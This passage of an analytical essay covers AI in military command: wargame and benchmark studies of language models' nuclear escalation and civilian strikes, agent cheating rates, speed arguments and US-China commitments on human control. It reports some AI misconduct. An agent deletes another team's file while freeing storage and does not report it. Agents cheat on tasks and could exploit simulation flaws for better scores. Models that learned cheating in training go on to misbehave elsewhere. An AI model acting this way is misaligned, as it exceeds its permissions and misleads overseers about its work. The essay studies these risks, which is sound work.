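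The rates per decision are lower than these figures suggest. Six countries each took three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, so about 1.4 percent of Llama's actions were strikes on civilian targets. That is still far too many for a military headquarters, since deliberately bombing a hospital full of patients is a war crime. But half the actions on the list of available actions were strikes, and a third of those were on civilian targets. The casualty figures also came from only three historical attacks for each type of target. Drinkall acknowledges that the list may have encouraged aggression and that the study had no human players for comparison.

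### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The choices ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

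| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games reaching a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both of its all-out wars came from the accident rule, which pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

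GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. An official who had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it almost too cautious. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

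No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats only 25 percent of the time. A planner that never proposes concessions would be a poor adviser in crises that usually end with both sides giving something up, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

### The same question, five times

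*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers cast real countries as the decision-maker and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, helped run the study, although the results do little to promote its product.

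In the escalation scenarios, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended use in less than 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

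The answers were unstable. All five agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model's recommendations included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some disagreement was inevitable because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation. But a staff officer who asks once sees only one answer and can't tell that the next might have been the opposite. Asking several times would easily reveal this, though agreement wouldn't make the advice good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

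### Whether a game predicts conduct in a headquarters

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but recommended using them in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Some of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use them. A model with a 2 percent chance per turn would use them at least once in about 27 percent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament, which is still far below the 64 percent in Payne's games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up of those games, including an opponent who retaliates and a territory score that decides who wins.

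If changing the format makes that much difference with the same model, neither figure predicts how often AI would recommend nuclear use in a real headquarters. The models also had to play leaders or pick from a menu, whereas a planning tool would prepare options for a staff, with different instructions and secret information. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the menu in a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19 percent of the time. Their alternatives usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, as diplomats do.

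Comparisons are more useful. The three models Drinkall tested differed widely in how often they attacked civilians in the same crises, so a ministry that chooses a model is also choosing how aggressive its first draft plans will be. The ministry could run the finished planning tool, with its real instructions, through hundreds of simulated crises with and without deadlines. These tests could rule out a bad tool, though they wouldn't prove that a tool is safe.

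### How often agents break the rules

A planning agent can also fail by cheating at its task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

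| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are averages over 25 scenarios. The best models cheat much less than the worst, but if a headquarters gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day and they cheated on 0.8 percent of them, it would still have eight incidents a day to find.

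None of the published examples involves a military task, so the rate in a headquarters could be higher or lower. The kind of failure is easier to predict. Thunderforge tests plans in simulations, and an agent that wants a good score could exploit a flaw in the simulation, such as by relying on tanks that never run out of fuel. The plan would score well but fail in practice. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere. The study gives some support to the warning in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) that small violations point to worse ones when more is at stake.

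### Whether the faster side wins

The usual argument for giving AI the authority to decide, rather than only advise, is speed. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster acts while the other is still responding to an earlier situation. According to *Media Monitor*, the Pentagon's current concept for joint warfare likewise holds that the force that decides faster wins. If people are the slowest part of the cycle, each side has a reason to remove them, and a stronger one once the other side has done so.

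This argument is convincing for missile defence, where armed forces accepted it decades ago. Most operations are limited less by the speed of command decisions than by other things, such as how long forces take to move. Suppose that a staff takes 10 hours to plan an attack and the division then takes 72 hours to move into position. Software that planned instantly would shorten the operation by 12 percent. If the commander then spent an hour questioning the plan, the operation would still be 11 percent shorter than before. A fleet crossing the Pacific has even more time. Cyberattacks and strikes on mobile launchers are quicker, but a commander can authorize these in advance, within limits, without handing the campaign over to AI.

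Leaders also guard their authority. Eisenhower kept tightening the instructions that let his commanders use nuclear weapons without him, and the Soviet marshal Akhromeev reportedly refused an automatic trigger. Politicians who won't let a general widen a war are unlikely to give that power to a program. Resistance is weaker at lower levels of command. A garrison that has lost contact with headquarters already has to act without orders, and its practical choice may be between software and a tired captain. AI is more likely to gain authority in such units than among national leaders.

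The third reply is that a machine's mistake can lose the war. A bad campaign plan can destroy the army that follows it, so commanders have much stronger reasons to test AI that makes command decisions than to test AI that chooses targets. This reason for caution works only if they have some idea how often the software is wrong, and they get few chances to find out. A leader who expects to lose may also accept a gamble he would normally refuse.

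Together these replies make a general race to remove people from command unlikely, but they don't cover a clash between two systems that are both allowed to return fire. If each responds within seconds, a mistaken shot at sea could lead to several exchanges before either government hears of the first. Neither side would gain from its speed, since the other is equally fast, and both would have less time to stop the fighting.

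### The party and its army

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders. This arrangement could encourage the party to use AI in command. Party leaders have long doubted their officers, and Chinese military newspapers have for years published complaints that some commanders cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and software could compensate for its officers' inexperience. It could also let party leaders direct distant units in detail without relying on generals, several of whom Xi Jinping has removed.

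But a party that worries about the loyalty of its generals has reason to worry about a machine too. A commissar can question an officer and threaten his career, but neither works on a language model. The engineers who maintain the model would gain influence, and the party might find it hard to supervise them. Subordinates used to reporting good news would also feed the model false data.

The party could plausibly compromise by using AI to watch and advise its officers while keeping decisions with its top leaders. That would limit the authority of machines, but also of local commanders who might notice a mistake. If war then cut the links to Beijing, units with little practice making their own decisions might depend heavily on whatever software they had. There is too little public evidence to say which tendency is stronger.

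### What the presidents promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. It still seems to stand, since in August 2026 Jensen and colleagues listed both countries among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will keep this decision. The other five are Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have made no such commitment.

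Presidents Trump and Xi have since discussed military AI more broadly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

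Bessent's full remarks are more limited. He said that "SI" should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). SI stands for "super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders prefer to the term "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent didn't define "major", and a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding might well permit a drone that picks its own targets.

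The agreement is nevertheless some evidence that rivalry does not make restraint impossible. Each leader promised to keep a power he wants to keep anyway, so the promise is easy to believe and requires him to give up little.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. A weaker state that is losing ground might automate its response to try to deter an attack. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automation may be more credible because people have less chance to back out. A state could therefore want automation even if its rival had no AI. Russia's position could also allow automation, since Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack, could count as being under human control if an officer in a bunker had to press the last button.

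### Influence without the button

AI can affect whether a president launches a missile without having the authority to launch one itself. It can help decide what counts as an attack, how likely an attack seems, and which responses are presented to the president. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting all its forces, which relies on AI to organize incoming information, also calls for integrating nuclear command and communications. Software built to speed up conventional war could therefore inform a nuclear decision, even though the strategy doesn't put AI in charge of the weapons.

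In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had detected nothing. He could make that judgment because he had evidence from outside the satellite system. If software had merged all the data into one warning marked "high confidence", he might not have known that the radar disagreed.

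Errors in warning and in advice can also reinforce each other. Suppose that a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm once in ten years. During a tense week, intelligence software estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the enemy will attack. If the alarm then sounds, a president who trusts that estimate should conclude that the alarm is about 84 percent likely to be real. If the true chance that week was 1 in 1,000, the correct figure is about 34 percent. The president would still make the decision alone, so officials could truthfully say that a human was in control, even though the software's error had made an attack seem much more likely than it was.
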